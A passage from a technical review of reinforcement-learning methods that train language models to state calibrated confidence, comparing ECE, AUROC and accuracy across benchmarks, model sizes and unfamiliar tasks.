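| OpenBookQA | 94.4%, 0.049 | 95.6%, 0.018 | 91.8%, 0.043 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 88.8%, 0.107 | 88.5%, 0.071 | 88.1%, 0.039 |
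| XSTest | 86.2%, 0.135 | 88.7%, 0.064 | 86.8%, 0.068 |

The adjustment lowered ECE in all 12 comparisons across three model sizes, and accuracy generally changed little. Accuracy fell most on CommonsenseQA with the 4-billion-parameter model, from 81.8% to 79.2%.

Some overconfidence is built into the method. Suppose a model chooses between two options and is right 88% of the time but can't tell which decisions are wrong. The target is 100% for the right decisions and 50% for the wrong ones, so the average target is 94%, 6 points above the model's accuracy. This may explain much of the remaining ECE of 0.071 on OpenAI Moderation. Supervised training doesn't have this bias because it pushes the probability towards the correct option when the model is wrong.

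### Studies that report confident errors

Most of this research reports ECE, the Brier score and AUROC. *From Meta-Thought to Execution* (January 2026) reports a rate of confident errors for a different change to reasoning training. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell by more than a third, from 24.43% to 15.34%, but the measure is nonstandard and the threshold for a confident answer was only 0.5. A wrong answer just above that threshold would usually be called hesitant, so the figures don't show whether errors above 90% confidence also became rarer. They also can't be compared with the limits calculated for RLCR, which use stated confidence and a 90% threshold.

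RL-ARC focuses on the error rate among a model's most confident answers. This rate matters to anyone who acts on confident answers without checking them. But a model could lower it by being highly confident less often, so the rate is most informative when reported with the share of answers that count as confident.

ECE can also improve without any reduction in these confident errors. A method might lower ECE only by raising a model's confidence on easy questions where it was underconfident. These studies could check for this with the data they already collect, by reporting the number of right and wrong answers above and below 90% confidence, before and after training.

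### New tasks and larger models

The gains from RLCR vary a great deal on tasks it didn't train on. These are the six tests behind the averages for the model trained on HotpotQA:

| Test | Accuracy after RLCR | ECE after RLVR | ECE after RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
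| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 |

ECE improved greatly on the tests where the model got many answers wrong, stayed the same on GSM8K and got worse on CommonsenseQA. On CommonsenseQA, fewer than 9% of the answers were wrong, so overconfidence can explain less than a third of the ECE of 0.30, and the rest must be underconfidence. Underconfidence doesn't create confident errors, but it would send many right answers to a human checker unnecessarily.

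A model that lowered its confidence to a middling level on every question would show much the same pattern. RLCR did more than that on TriviaQA and CommonsenseQA, raising AUROC from 0.50 to 0.73 on both. On GPQA, however, AUROC reached only 0.55, which means the model's confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, so most of the improvement there must come from a general drop in confidence.

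Training on mathematics carried over less well to obscure facts. On SimpleQA, the mathematics version of RLCR got 12.0% of answers right with an average confidence of about 66%. Its ECE of 0.54 was better than the 0.84 after RLVR on the same problems, but still poor. Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to the same question and added up the model's confidence in each distinct answer. Only one can be right, so the total shouldn't exceed 100%. The total was close to that on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar tasks, so the model was too confident in contradictory answers. The researchers suggest training on a wider range of tasks.

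The evidence on larger models is thin. On the six other tests, RLCR also lowered ECE from 0.48 to 0.20 for OLMo-2-7B and from 0.29 to 0.17 for Qwen3-8B. DCPO worked on a model with 14 billion parameters and *CALIBER* on one with 30 billion. These results give no sign that the methods stop working as models grow, but commercial models also go through much longer and more varied training, which could strengthen or weaken the effect.

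Some AI companies are studying these rewards. The models in *CALIBER* use the architectures of Cohere's Command R7B and North Mini Code, and Yaldiz and colleagues did their work at Amazon's AWS AI Labs. These are research experiments, so they don't show that either company uses such rewards to train the models it sells.
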